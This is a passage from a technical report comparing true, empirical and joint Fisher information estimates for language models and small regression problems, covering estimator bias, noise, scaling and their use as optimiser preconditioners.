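Every cross-term vanishes in this way, so the Fisher of a response is the expected sum of the Fishers of its tokens:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[s s^\top\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_t f(x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $f(x, y_{<t})$ is the true Fisher of the single next-token prediction after the prefix $y_{<t}$. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) prove this for the diagonal in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity Through the Lens of Fisher*. They cover responses of different lengths by setting all scores after the last token to zero. They also note that the cancellation holds only on average. For example, if a response has two tokens with scores 1 and −1, the sum of the squared scores is 2, but the square of the summed scores is 0.

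The same paper rewrites the diagonal entry of $f$ for a parameter as a variance. Each possible next token's logit has a derivative with respect to that parameter, and the entry is the variance of these derivatives under the model's probabilities. For example, after "She drank a cup of", a parameter that raises the logits of "tea" and "coffee" equally has a small token Fisher, provided those two words have most of the probability.

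### Why fixed text behaves differently

In human-written text, the next token comes from the writer's distribution, so the average token score is generally not zero and the cross-terms need not cancel.

Suppose 100 independent tokens have scores for some parameter, each with mean 0.1 and variance 1. Each squared score averages $1 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$, so the sum of the squared scores averages 101. The summed score has mean 10 and variance 100, so its square averages $100 + 10^2 = 200$. For $T$ tokens whose scores have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, these averages are $T\sigma^2 + T\mu^2$ and $T\sigma^2 + T^2\mu^2$, respectively.

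| Tokens in the response | Square each token, then sum | Sum the tokens, then square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 101 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 11,000 |

If the mean were zero and the variance the same, both methods would give the number of tokens. The mean of 0.1 barely changes the token version at any length, but it accounts for most of the response version at 1,000 tokens. A nonzero mean like this is likely when the training responses share a style the model has not yet learned, because many tokens then push the same parameter in the same direction. Squaring whole responses gives these parameters large entries, which reflect the training signal more than the curvature.

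The cross-terms can also be negative. Suppose the model overestimates how often words repeat, and consider a parameter that raises the logit of one rare word. The score is positive where the text uses the word. The model then assigns the word too much probability at the following positions, where the text does not repeat it, so those scores are negative. Summing the scores before squaring lets them offset each other, so the response version can be smaller than the token version.

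The choice of unit also limits the full matrix's rank. A thousand responses of 500 tokens each give an empirical Fisher of rank at most 500,000 if the program sums outer products of token scores, but at most 1,000 if it sums outer products of response scores.

### Two true Fishers for text

The true Fisher has an ambiguity of its own, because a token's distribution depends on the text before it. That text can come from the training data or from the model:

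$$F_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_t f(x_n, y_{n,<t}), \qquad F_{\text{gen}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)}\Big[\sum_t f(x_n, y_{<t})\Big]$$

For the data-prefix Fisher, $F_{\text{data}}$, the program samples a next token at each position of the training response but never feeds the sampled tokens back into the text. For the generated-response Fisher, $F_{\text{gen}}$, the model writes the whole response, so an unusual early token changes every later prefix. $F_{\text{gen}}$ is the true Fisher as this report first defined it, with whole responses as outputs.

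The data-prefix Fisher matches the curvature of the supervised loss, which sums $-\log p_\theta(y_{n,t} \mid x_n, y_{n,<t})$ and evaluates every prediction after a training prefix. This version of the true Fisher therefore equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, with the earlier training tokens counted as part of each input. The generated-response Fisher describes how quickly the model's distribution over complete responses changes, which is what matters for limiting the KL divergence between two policies.

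The data-prefix Fisher and the generated-response Fisher can differ greatly. Suppose a model begins its responses with "Certainly" 90 percent of the time and "Hmm" 10 percent of the time, and then chooses between two words. After "Certainly" it gives one of them a probability of 0.99, and after "Hmm" it gives each 0.5. In both cases, the same single parameter shifts the logit difference between the two words. The token Fisher is 0.0099 after "Certainly" and 0.25 after "Hmm". If every training response begins with "Hmm", the data-prefix Fisher is 0.25, which is also the exact second derivative of the loss. The generated-response Fisher is $0.9 \times 0.0099 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.034$, about seven times smaller. Neither value has sampling error or depends on an observed label, so drawing more samples would not close the gap.

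### Batches and the Gauss–Newton–Bartlett estimator

The cancellation between tokens also occurs between the examples in a batch, which makes it possible to estimate the diagonal of the true Fisher with little compute. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sophia*, use this estimate in an optimiser for pre-training language models and call it the Gauss–Newton–Bartlett estimator. They credit its first use to Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*. "Bartlett" refers to the two identities derived earlier for outputs drawn from the model: the average score is zero, and the score's outer product is linked to the second derivatives.

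For one prediction, the Gauss–Newton matrix equals the true Fisher. It is therefore the average of $\hat g \hat g^\top$ over labels drawn from the model, where $\hat g$ is the gradient of the loss at the drawn label. Its diagonal is the average of the entrywise square $\hat g^2$.

For a batch of $B$ predictions, one could square each gradient $\hat g_b$ and average the squares, but standard software returns only the average gradient. The first Bartlett identity solves this problem. The sampled labels are independent, so for each parameter

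$$B\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \hat g_b\Big)^2\right] = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \mathbb{E}[\hat g_b^2] + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b \neq c} \mathbb{E}[\hat g_b]\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_c] = \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \mathbb{E}[\hat g_b^2]$$

The squared average gradient times $B$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the Fisher's diagonal. The estimator from *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, described earlier, applies the same identity to generated responses. Liu and colleagues sample labels for the training batch's inputs, which gives the data-prefix version.

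With observed labels, the last step fails. Suppose the per-example gradients for one parameter have mean $g$ and variance $v$, and the batch is a random draw from the data. Then

$$B\,\mathbb{E}[\bar g^2] = v + B g^2$$

where $\bar g$ is the batch's average gradient. Squaring each example separately would give $v + g^2$. With $v = 1$ and $g = 0.1$, the batch version averages 1.01 for a single example, 5.8 for a batch of 480 and 101 for a batch of 10,000. The model and the data are the same in all three cases, and so is the curvature. For very large batches, $Bg^2$ dominates, and the estimate contains almost no information beyond the gradient itself.

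The Gauss–Newton–Bartlett estimate of the Hessian's diagonal is still biased, because the Gauss–Newton matrix omits the curvature of the logits. Liu and colleagues compare it with Hutchinson's estimator, which is unbiased. Hutchinson's estimator draws a random vector $u$ with independent standard normal entries and computes $u_i (Hu)_i$ for each parameter. The average is $H_{ii}$, since $\mathbb{E}[u_i u_j]$ is 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. But this method requires a Hessian-vector product, and its estimates can be negative, unlike the Gauss–Newton–Bartlett estimate, which is a square.

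### The joint Fisher

Adam and related optimisers square the average gradient of a batch with observed labels, so the standard empirical Fisher does not describe what they store. Lin, Dangel and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Remove the Square-Root in Adaptive Gradient Methods?*, propose a Fisher matrix that does. They treat all the labels in a dataset as one random vector with joint probability

$$p_\theta(y_1, \dots, y_N \mid x_1, \dots, x_N) = \prod_n p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)$$

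The score of this vector is the sum of the individual scores. Its Fisher is the expected outer product of that sum, and the cross-terms again vanish under the model. The joint Fisher is therefore the ordinary true Fisher, summed over examples. Replacing the model's labels with the observed ones gives different matrices, however. With $g_n$ the gradient of example $n$, they are

$$\tilde F_{\text{standard}} = \sum_n g_n g_n^\top, \qquad \tilde F_{\text{joint}} = \Big(\sum_n g_n\Big)\Big(\sum_n g_n\Big)^\top$$

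*Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) describes them as two different biased approximations of the same matrix. The joint version always has rank one. Lin and colleagues prove that a batch gives an unbiased estimate of the full joint Fisher if the labels come from the model, and acknowledge that this fails for the empirical version. In the notation above, the batch version averages $v + Bg^2$ per example, while the full dataset gives $Ng^2$.

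The joint construction gives the squared batch gradient a precise name, but does not make it an accurate estimate of curvature. In the earlier example with two groups of prompts, the full gradient is zero at the minimum, so the joint empirical Fisher of the full dataset is also zero, while the true Fisher is 0.274 and the standard empirical Fisher is 0.384. Small random batches would do better, because when $g = 0$ their scaled squared gradients average $v$, which is 0.384 here. At a minimum, the batch version therefore has the same error on average as the standard empirical Fisher. Away from a minimum, it has an additional error that depends on the batch size.

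Lin and colleagues point out that their methods never rely on a single outer product. The methods average over earlier steps and start the preconditioner at a nonzero value, which prevents division by a vanishing gradient. This stabilises the update but doesn't restore the missing curvature. *ASDL* (2023), a paper on a software library for preconditioning, calls the same outer product the batched empirical Fisher and states that it loses second-order information in large batches. It also reports that Shampoo, an optimiser built on this matrix, converged faster in large-batch training than methods without matrix preconditioning. This suggests that a preconditioner can help for reasons other than its accuracy as a curvature estimate.

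Li and colleagues trained small image networks on a series of tasks and compared the two empirical versions as measures of which parameters an old task depends on. The choice of unit hardly mattered for this purpose. Final accuracy was 99.6 percent with the standard version and 99.5 with the joint version on one benchmark, 94.6 and 95.6 on another, and 76.0 and 75.4 on the third. Neither version used sampled labels, so their similar accuracy does not show that either was close to the true Fisher.

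### The cost of each estimate

Computing the true Fisher exactly would require a term for every token in the vocabulary at every position, about 128,000 per position for Llama 3. Sampling avoids this. For the data-prefix version, one forward pass gives the model's probabilities at every position. The program draws a token at each position from those probabilities and runs one extra backward pass, the step that computes gradients. Liu and colleagues did this on every tenth step, with half of the batch, and total compute for a 770-million-parameter model rose by about 5 percent. The generated-response version takes more compute because the model has to generate each response token by token before the backward pass.

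The empirical Fisher needs no extra gradient computation only if the program squares the batch gradient, which training computes anyway. The standard version needs a separate gradient for each example. According to Li and colleagues, many practitioners compute these one example at a time, which is slower than processing examples in parallel. Their run times for the standard empirical diagonal ranged from 2.5 seconds, for pruning an image network, to more than 14 hours, for comparing language tasks. Software such as BackPACK can extract per-example quantities during an ordinary backward pass, but Li and colleagues report that it does not support layer normalisation, a standard component of language models.

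In ordinary software, an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher's diagonal takes one extra backward pass over a batch, while the standard empirical diagonal can take one pass per example. This weakens the usual computational argument for the empirical Fisher. The empirical diagonal can also be estimated with one extra pass, by multiplying each example's loss by +1 or −1 at random before the backward pass. The random signs make the cross-terms average to zero, so the squared sum of the signed gradients is an unbiased estimate of $\sum_n g_n^2$. Giving every token its own random sign does the same for the token version. However, this method takes as many extra passes as estimating the true Fisher and still estimates only the empirical one.

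### Noise, and the bias accepted to avoid it

Sampled estimates of the Fisher are noisy. In the yes/no model with $p = 0.9$, the true value is 0.09, but a single draw gives either 0.01 or 0.81, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Reducing the standard deviation to 10 percent of the true value requires averaging about 710 draws. At $p = 0.99$ it requires about 9,700, because nearly all of the Fisher comes from an answer that the model gives, on average, once in a hundred draws. This case is common because language models are very confident about many tokens.

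The empirical Fisher has no sampling noise for a fixed dataset, and for a single prediction this advantage can outweigh its bias. If the observed answer is "yes", the empirical Fisher's squared error is $(0.09 - 0.01)^2 = 0.0064$. An estimate from one model draw has an expected squared error of 0.0576, nine times as much. Averaging nine draws brings the expected error down to 0.0064, and averaging more reduces it further. If the observed answer is "no", the empirical Fisher's squared error is 0.52, and even one draw does better on average. Sampling compares more favourably over a large dataset, because independent sampling errors average out and a shared bias does not.

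Soen and Sun (2024), in *Trade-Offs of Diagonal Fisher Information Matrix Estimators*, derive the variance of the squared-score estimator for general networks. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of sampled outputs and grows with the fourth power of the derivatives of the network's outputs. The Fisher grows with the square of those derivatives, so multiplying all the derivatives by a constant leaves the relative error unchanged. They also study an estimator that averages negative second derivatives at sampled outputs. It has zero variance for the weights of the last layer, where the logits are linear in the parameters, but second derivatives take a lot of computation in other layers. In their small natural-gradient experiments, the squared-score estimator had high variance and produced an unstable learning curve.

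The batch shortcut adds its own noise. Each entry of an average of many independent sampled gradients is roughly normal with mean zero, so its square has a standard deviation $\sqrt 2$ times the square's mean. Multiplying the square by $B$ leaves this relative error unchanged, so a larger batch does not help. Squaring each example's gradient separately and averaging the squares would reduce the error in proportion to $1/\sqrt B$. Liu and colleagues instead average over time, giving each new estimate a weight of 0.01. If the model's parameters did not change, this would reduce the relative error to about 10 percent. But the average covers roughly the last hundred estimates, or a thousand training steps, so it partly describes earlier versions of the model.

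### What a paper has to report

Four procedures from these papers show how much the word "Fisher" leaves open:

| Procedure | Labels | Text before each prediction | Unit squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton–Bartlett, Liu and colleagues | Sampled from the model | Training data | Batch |
| Diagonal Fisher, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng | Sampled from the model | Generated by the model | Response |
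| Standard empirical Fisher, Li and colleagues | Observed | Training data | Example |
| Joint empirical Fisher, Lin and colleagues | Observed | Training data | Dataset or batch |

Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng report enough detail to reconstruct their Fisher estimate. They took 800 prompts from the training set and generated one response to each at temperature 1, without excluding unlikely tokens. For each response, they summed the scores of all its tokens, including the stopping token, and squared the sum.

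A sampling temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier, so the labels no longer come from the model's own distribution, under which the score averages to zero. In the yes/no model, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of sampling "yes" from 0.9 to 0.988 and lowers the average squared score from 0.09 to 0.02. Drawing more samples would not correct this error.

A paper also has to state whether it masks the prompt, that is, leaves the prompt's tokens out of the score. Supervised fine-tuning often computes the loss on the response alone. With a 900-token prompt and a 100-token response, nine tenths of the terms in an unmasked token-level Fisher come from predictions that this loss excludes. Squaring the summed score of the observed text without masking also adds cross-terms between prompt and response.

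The last choice is the scale. Averaging the loss over $B$ predictions, like any weight below 1, shrinks the squared gradient more than the Hessian, and multiplying the squared gradient by $B$ corrects this. Lin and colleagues explain why treating the averaged loss as a log-likelihood does not avoid the problem. Dividing a log-probability by $B$ raises the probability to the power $1/B$, and the results no longer sum to one. For $B = 2$, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.95 and 0.32.

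For text, $B$ must be the number of terms the loss averages over. Dangel and colleagues note that the cross-entropy loss in the machine-learning library PyTorch, when set to average, divides by the number of individual predictions. For a batch of 480 sequences with 1,024 predicted tokens each, $B$ is therefore 491,520. Using 480 instead would make the estimate 1,024 times too small.

No single factor works if the loss averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses. A 10-token response and a 1,000-token response then have equal weight in the loss, but if their tokens have similar Fisher matrices, squaring the weighted scores gives the short response 100 times the weight of the long one. With sampled labels, multiplying each token's loss by the square root of its weight before the backward pass fixes this.

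The wrong scale can prevent an optimiser from learning. *AdaFisher* (2024), a paper on a Fisher-based optimiser, reports that Adam without its square root fails to learn unless the user adds a scaling factor proportional to the batch size.

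## Small controlled problems where the answer can be computed

The full Fisher matrix and Hessian of a large language model are too large to write out, so much of the case against the empirical Fisher comes from problems with only a few parameters. In these problems, researchers can compute all three matrices exactly and compare the updates they give. Most are linear or logistic regression problems.

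### Squared residuals in least squares

In least-squares regression, a model $f_\theta(x)$ predicts a number, and the loss is the average of $\tfrac12 r_n^2$, where the residual $r_n = f_\theta(x_n) - y_n$ is the error on example $n$. Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of a model that gives $y$ a normal distribution with mean $f_\theta(x)$ and variance 1. The score is $-r_n \nabla f_\theta(x_n)$, so

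$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \nabla f_n \nabla f_n^\top, \qquad \tilde F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n r_n^2\, \nabla f_n \nabla f_n^\top, \qquad H = F + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n r_n \nabla^2 f_n$$

The true Fisher contains no residuals because the squared residual averages 1 over outputs drawn from the model. The empirical Fisher weights each example by its observed squared residual, so an error of 10 counts 10,000 times as much as an error of 0.1. In a linear model, $\nabla^2 f_n$ is zero, so the true Fisher equals the Hessian whatever the residuals are. Weighting by squared residuals makes the empirical Fisher vanish in the overparameterised networks that Kunstner and colleagues describe, while the Hessian generally does not.

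Residuals that never vanish can also distort the empirical Fisher. Suppose a model estimates the mean of a set of vectors by least squares. The Hessian and the true Fisher are both the identity matrix, but Thomas and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher at the minimum is the covariance matrix of the data. If one coordinate has variance 100 and another 0.01, the empirical Fisher gives curvatures of 100 and 0.01 where the true value is 1 for both, and more data does not correct this. In their second example, linear regression with constant noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected empirical Fisher at the true parameters is $\sigma^2$ times the Hessian, so only its scale can be wrong.

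### Why steps grow as the gradient shrinks

Martens reduces the problem to one parameter and one data point. The model predicts $\theta$ and the observed value is 0, so the loss is $\theta^2/2$ and the gradient is $\theta$. The true Fisher and the second derivative are both 1, while the empirical Fisher is $\theta^2$. Dividing the gradient by the empirical Fisher gives a step proportional to $1/\theta$:

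| Distance from the minimum | Gradient divided by true Fisher | Gradient divided by empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 |

With a step size of 0.1, moving from $\theta = 10$ to $\theta = 0.5$ takes about 500 updates with the empirical Fisher and 29 with the true Fisher. From 0.5, the next three empirical Fisher updates move $\theta$ to 0.3, −0.03 and 2.97, so it almost reaches the minimum and then jumps far away.

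Dividing the gradient by the square root of the empirical Fisher makes every step the same length. The parameter then approaches the minimum at constant speed and ends up jumping back and forth across it, unless the step size shrinks. Martens concludes that even with a suitable schedule, the parameter converges only about as fast as the step size shrinks, typically in proportion to $1/k$ or $1/\sqrt{k}$ after $k$ updates. With the true Fisher, any fixed step size $\alpha$ between 0 and 2 multiplies the error by $|1-\alpha|$ at each update.

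Damping makes the step proportional to $\theta/(\theta^2+\lambda)$, which no longer grows without bound near zero, because the method behaves like ordinary gradient descent there. Far from the minimum, however, $\theta^2$ is much larger than $\lambda$, so the steps are still too short. A $\lambda$ large enough to fix this would make the method behave like gradient descent throughout the run.

Martens acknowledges that his example has no gradient noise, and that such fast convergence is impossible in most realistic stochastic training. He argues that a good optimiser should still converge nearly that fast when the noise is low, such as early in training, when a little data may be enough to estimate the gradient well. He also suggests that methods which average squared gradients over earlier steps may avoid the problem, because the average can shrink more slowly than the current gradient does.

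### When the direction is wrong too

With two parameters, the empirical Fisher can also change the update's direction. Suppose a line being fitted to two data points currently predicts values that are too high by 0.5 at $x=2$ and by 2 at $x=3$. A natural gradient step of size 1 lowers the predictions by 0.5 and 2, removing both errors. The same step with the empirical Fisher lowers them by the reciprocals, 2 and 0.5.

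The natural gradient does this by raising the intercept by 2.5 and lowering the slope by 1.5, whereas the empirical Fisher update lowers the intercept by 5 and raises the slope by 1.5. The two updates point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.97. A small enough step with the empirical Fisher still reduces the loss, as it would with any positive definite preconditioner, but the full step leaves errors of −1.5 and 1.5 and slightly increases the loss.

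Kunstner and colleagues show the same kind of distortion on a larger dataset. They generated 1,000 points from a line with intercept 2 and slope 2, plus noise. The inputs came from a lognormal distribution, which is skewed and occasionally produces very large values. They then plotted the update each method would make at different intercepts and slopes. The natural gradient adapted to the curvature of the loss, while the empirical Fisher gave worse updates than plain gradient descent.

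This distortion depends on the inputs. Liu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, study linear regression with normally distributed inputs, no label noise and unlimited data. They prove that at every parameter setting, the empirical Fisher lies between $2\ell$ and $6\ell$ times the true Fisher in every direction, where $\ell$ is the current loss. The ratio of curvatures in any two directions is therefore off by at most a factor of three.

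For inputs with mean zero, the update itself comes out even better. The empirical Fisher is then

$$\tilde F = 2\ell F + 2\,\nabla L\, \nabla L^\top$$

Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the current parameters and the best ones. Since $\nabla L = F\Delta$ and $\nabla L^\top \Delta = 2\ell$, multiplying $\tilde F$ by $\Delta$ gives $\tilde F \Delta = 6\ell\,\nabla L$, so $\tilde F^{-1}\nabla L = \Delta/(6\ell)$. The update points at the minimum, but its length is off by a factor of $1/(6\ell)$, which grows as the loss falls. Linear regression can therefore produce Martens's scale error without any error in direction.

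### Wrong curvature at the minimum of a good classifier

Kunstner and colleagues next tested the claim that the empirical Fisher becomes accurate once a model fits well. They trained logistic regression, which predicts one of two classes from a weighted sum of the inputs, on three artificial datasets, each with 1,000 points and two features. In the first dataset, both classes had the same covariance, which makes logistic regression a well-specified model. In the second, one class was more spread out than the other. In the third, the two features had a negative correlation in one class and a positive correlation in the other.

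At the minimum, the empirical Fisher closely matched the true Fisher on the first dataset, where the model was well specified. On the other two, where the model was misspecified, it gave a quadratic approximation of the loss with clearly the wrong shape. Yet accuracy was at least 85 percent on the two misspecified problems and only 73 percent on the well-specified one, so high accuracy is not evidence that the conditions for agreement hold. The difference in accuracy may be smaller than reported, because the class distributions printed in the paper's appendix would allow about 84 percent on the well-specified problem.

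The empirical Fisher had similar errors in linear regression. At the minimum, it had the wrong scale when the real noise had a larger variance than the model assumed. It was also wrong when the data followed a curve but the model fitted a straight line.

### Optimisation on real datasets

Kunstner and colleagues also compared the matrices as preconditioners on real data, running each method for 100 updates on the full dataset. They chose each method's step size and damping by grid search, keeping the run with the lowest final loss.

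The empirical Fisher's performance varied widely across datasets. It did well on a1a, a classification dataset with 1,605 examples. On BreastCancer, with 683 examples, its updates had the right direction but poorly chosen lengths, and training was slow. On the Boston housing data, a regression problem with 506 examples, its updates at times pointed almost opposite to the natural gradient. It also did poorly on four more regression datasets.

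The starting point favoured the empirical Fisher in the two classification problems. All parameters began at zero, so the model gave both classes a probability of one half, where the empirical and true Fisher matrices are equal. Classification residuals also cannot exceed 1, which limits how much one example can dominate, while regression residuals have no such limit.

The step sizes chosen by the grid search show how unstable the scale of the empirical Fisher is:

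| Dataset | Task | Best step size, true Fisher | Best step size, empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1a | Classification | 1.8 | 0.42 |
| BreastCancer | Classification | 1.3 | 0.056 |
| Boston | Regression | 1.3 | 0.056 |
| Wine | Regression | 1.0 | 0.042 |
| Energy | Regression | 1.0 | 7.5 |
| Yacht | Regression | 0.18 | 42 |
| Powerplant | Regression | 0.24 | 2,400 |

The best step sizes differ by a factor of 10 for the true Fisher and about 56,000 for the empirical Fisher. This is partly because the empirical Fisher depends on the units of the target. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies the residuals by 1,000 and the step size required with the empirical Fisher by a million, while the step size for the natural gradient doesn't need to change.

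Tuning the step size for each dataset does not fully solve the problem, because the right value also changes during a run. Kunstner and colleagues reran the Boston problem from different starting points with the same settings. Close to the minimum, the two methods behaved almost identically. Further away, large gradients made the empirical Fisher's steps very short. A larger step size would have helped there but caused oscillation near the minimum.

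### Directions and scale in small networks

The best small-scale evidence for the empirical Fisher comes from the image networks of Thomas and colleagues, where all three matrices soon had similar directions and only the empirical Fisher differed noticeably in scale. Their network with a single hidden layer had about 4,000 parameters. They trained each network for 750,000 steps and compared the matrices every 75,000 steps. They measured scale by the ratio of the traces, and direction by the cosine similarity between the matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers.

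The agreement in direction is evidence that Kunstner and colleagues' worst cases are not typical of trained networks. If overall scale were the only error, a well-chosen step size could correct it.

However, the cosine similarity mostly reflects the directions with the most curvature, while a preconditioner uses the inverse matrix, which is largest where curvature is smallest. For example, diagonal matrices with entries (100, 1) and (100, 0.01) have a cosine similarity of 0.99995, but their inverses differ by a factor of 100 in the second direction.

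In layers of about 2,500 parameters, Zhang and colleagues wrote the covariance of the gradients, which is proportional to the empirical Fisher near a minimum, in the basis of the Hessian's eigenvectors. If the two matrices shared the same eigenvectors, all correlations between different directions would be zero. In a small image network, the average size of these correlations was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 for a randomly rotated covariance. This agrees with Thomas and colleagues' finding that the directions are similar.

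The scale error varied by direction, so a single step size cannot correct it. With cross-entropy, the exponent in Zhang and colleagues' power law ranged from 1.08 to 1.51, depending on the dataset and network. If one direction has 10,000 times the curvature of another, an exponent of 1.08 exaggerates that ratio by a factor of 2, and an exponent of 1.51 by a factor of about 110.

Thomas and colleagues also show that the remaining difference between the matrices helps predict the gap between training and test loss. The Takeuchi information criterion estimates this gap as $\mathrm{Tr}(H^{-1}\tilde F)/N$, with the Hessian $H$ and the empirical Fisher $\tilde F$ both computed on the true data distribution. If the two matrices were equal, the estimate would be the number of parameters divided by $N$. On networks trained with 2,000 images of house numbers, the criterion matched the measured gap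 more closely than the parameter count did. In their wider set of networks, replacing the Hessian with the true Fisher made almost no difference to the predictions. Replacing it with the empirical Fisher would reduce the criterion to the parameter count divided by $N$.

### From small problems to large models

Thomas and colleagues decline to call the matrix an "empirical Fisher", and Kunstner and colleagues suggest "non-central second moment" of the gradient as a better name.

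A counterexample with two parameters can refute a general claim that the empirical Fisher captures curvature, but it cannot show how large the error is in a particular language model. Kunstner and colleagues kept their examples deliberately simple and used full-batch gradients, so they did not test whether the empirical Fisher helps with gradient noise. They also acknowledge that methods based on it work well in practice.

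Even an exact curvature matrix does not guarantee fast training when gradients are noisy. Thomas and colleagues simulated a quadratic loss with 20 parameters and gave Newton's method the exact Hessian. When the noise was mostly in high-curvature directions, Newton's method came within 0.01 of the minimum loss in 29 updates, while stochastic gradient descent took 2,090. When the same total noise was mostly in low-curvature directions, Newton's method took 2,663 updates and stochastic gradient descent took 1,731. Their measurements on networks suggest that common losses are closer to the first case. Still, an optimiser's speed does not directly test how accurately its preconditioner estimates curvature.

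Exact checks on larger models require restrictions that change the problem. *Adaptive Regularized Newton Method with Inexact Hessian* (2025) compares the empirical Fisher with the exact Hessian during supervised fine-tuning, but trains only the last classification layer to make the Hessian computable. The logits are linear in that layer's parameters, so the test excludes the curvature of the rest of the network. The difference between the two matrices stayed below a constant multiple of a power of the gradient's size. This satisfies the condition the paper's algorithm needs, but the constant can be large.

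Large models also have far more parameters than examples, while Kunstner and colleagues' regression problems had many more examples than parameters. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), a study that traces the outputs of vision-language models back to training examples, built an empirical Fisher from 32 examples for about 600 million parameters. This matrix has nonzero curvature in at most 32 directions, so damping alone determines its inverse in all the others. Preconditioning barely changed the gradient of a test example, with an alignment of 0.987 between the gradients before and after.

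A wrong curvature matrix has little effect in that setting, good or bad. Training can be different. A batch gradient is the average of its examples' gradients, so if the empirical Fisher is computed from the same examples, the whole gradient lies in the few directions that the matrix covers, and preconditioning can change it substantially.

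## Fine-tuning experiments with the empirical Fisher as preconditioner

Small regression problems show how the empirical Fisher can distort an update, but not how much the distortion matters for a language model. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* by fine-tuning pretrained models with the full empirical Fisher, rather than only its diagonal, as preconditioner. They compared it with the sampled Fisher, plain gradient descent and standard optimisers.

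### The same loss reduction for every example

Suppose a batch has $N$ examples, far fewer than the number of trainable parameters. Let $A$ be the matrix whose rows are the loss gradients $g_n$ of the individual examples. Wu and colleagues sum over examples instead of averaging, so the empirical Fisher is $A^\top A$ and the batch gradient is $A^\top \mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. With damping $\lambda$, the update is

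$$\Delta = -\eta\,(A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top \mathbf{1} = -\eta\, A^\top (A A^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

The second form follows from a standard matrix identity and requires inverting only an $N \times N$ matrix. To first order, the update changes the examples' losses by

$$A\Delta = -\eta\, A A^\top (A A^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{1} \approx -\eta\,\mathbf{1}$$

The approximation holds if the gradients are linearly independent and $\lambda$ is small compared with the eigenvalues of $AA^\top$. The update therefore aims to lower every example's loss by the same amount $\eta$, even if an example has almost no loss left. Its projection on the gradient of example $n$ is

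$$\frac{g_n^\top \Delta}{\|g_n\|} = -\frac{\eta}{\|g_n\|}$$

The update moves further along an example's gradient when that gradient is smaller, which Wu and colleagues call the inversely scaled projection. Examples the model has already learned usually have small gradients, so they have the most influence on the update.

In a simple example, a model has a separate logit for each of two yes/no prompts and gives the observed answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.99, so the gradients have sizes 0.5 and 0.01. Without damping, the empirical Fisher update moves the two logits by $2\eta$ and $100\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, each loss should fall by 0.1 to first order. The first loss falls by about that much, from 0.69 to 0.60. The second loss starts at only 0.01, so moving its logit by 10 lowers it by about 0.01, a tenth of the predicted reduction.

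The oversized step does no harm here because each prompt has its own parameters. In a real network, prompts share parameters, so a step that large for one prompt can change the answers to many others.

### Rescaling each example

The correction sets a different target for each example. Instead of $\eta$, the loss of example $n$ should fall by $\eta s_n$, where $s_n$ is the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the logits. For softmax with cross-entropy,

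$$s_n = \sum_i \left(p_{n,i} - [i = y_n]\right)^2$$

which approaches zero as the model becomes certain of the observed answer. The corrected update replaces $\mathbf{1}$ with the vector of these values:

$$\Delta = -\eta\, A^\top (A A^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} s$$

Without damping, this is equivalent to preconditioning the gradient with

$$F^\ast = \sum_n \frac{g_n g_n^\top}{s_n}$$

The method needs one extra number per example, and the backward pass already computes the gradient that determines it.

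The choice of $s_n$ comes from gradient descent on the logits. Changing the logits directly by $-\eta$ times their gradient would reduce the loss by $\eta s_n$ to first order. Preconditioning with $\sum_n J_n^\top J_n$, where $J_n$ holds the derivatives of the logits, has the same effect when the model has enough parameters. Wu and colleagues call this matrix Gauss–Newton, but it omits the factor $\mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^\top$, the curvature of the softmax loss, so it is not the Gauss–Newton matrix that equals the true Fisher.

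In least squares with one output, the omission makes no difference because $s_n$ is the squared residual, and dividing by it removes the empirical Fisher's extra weights and gives the true Fisher exactly. With softmax, the correction is only approximate. For the two prompts above, the corrected update moves the logits by $0.5\eta$ and $0.01\eta$, the same as plain gradient descent, while the natural gradient moves them by $2\eta$ and $1.01\eta$. The correction removes the huge step on the learned prompt, but the new step is too small relative to the step on the other prompt.

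Wu and colleagues also prove a convergence result for full-batch training with infinitely small steps and no damping. If the examples' gradients stay linearly independent, the probability of each training answer eventually exceeds $1 - 2/(t + C + 1)$ at time $t$, where $C$ depends on that answer's starting probability.

The corrected matrix still uses only observed labels, and its rank is no higher than the empirical Fisher's. If it works much better, the gradients of the observed answers must have contained useful directions that the empirical Fisher weighted badly.

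### Measuring closeness to the natural gradient

Computing the exact natural gradient for comparison is impractical on a large model. Wu and colleagues instead judge an update $\Delta$ by

$$\gamma(\Delta) = \frac{\sqrt{\Delta^\top F \Delta}}{|\Delta^\top \nabla L|}$$

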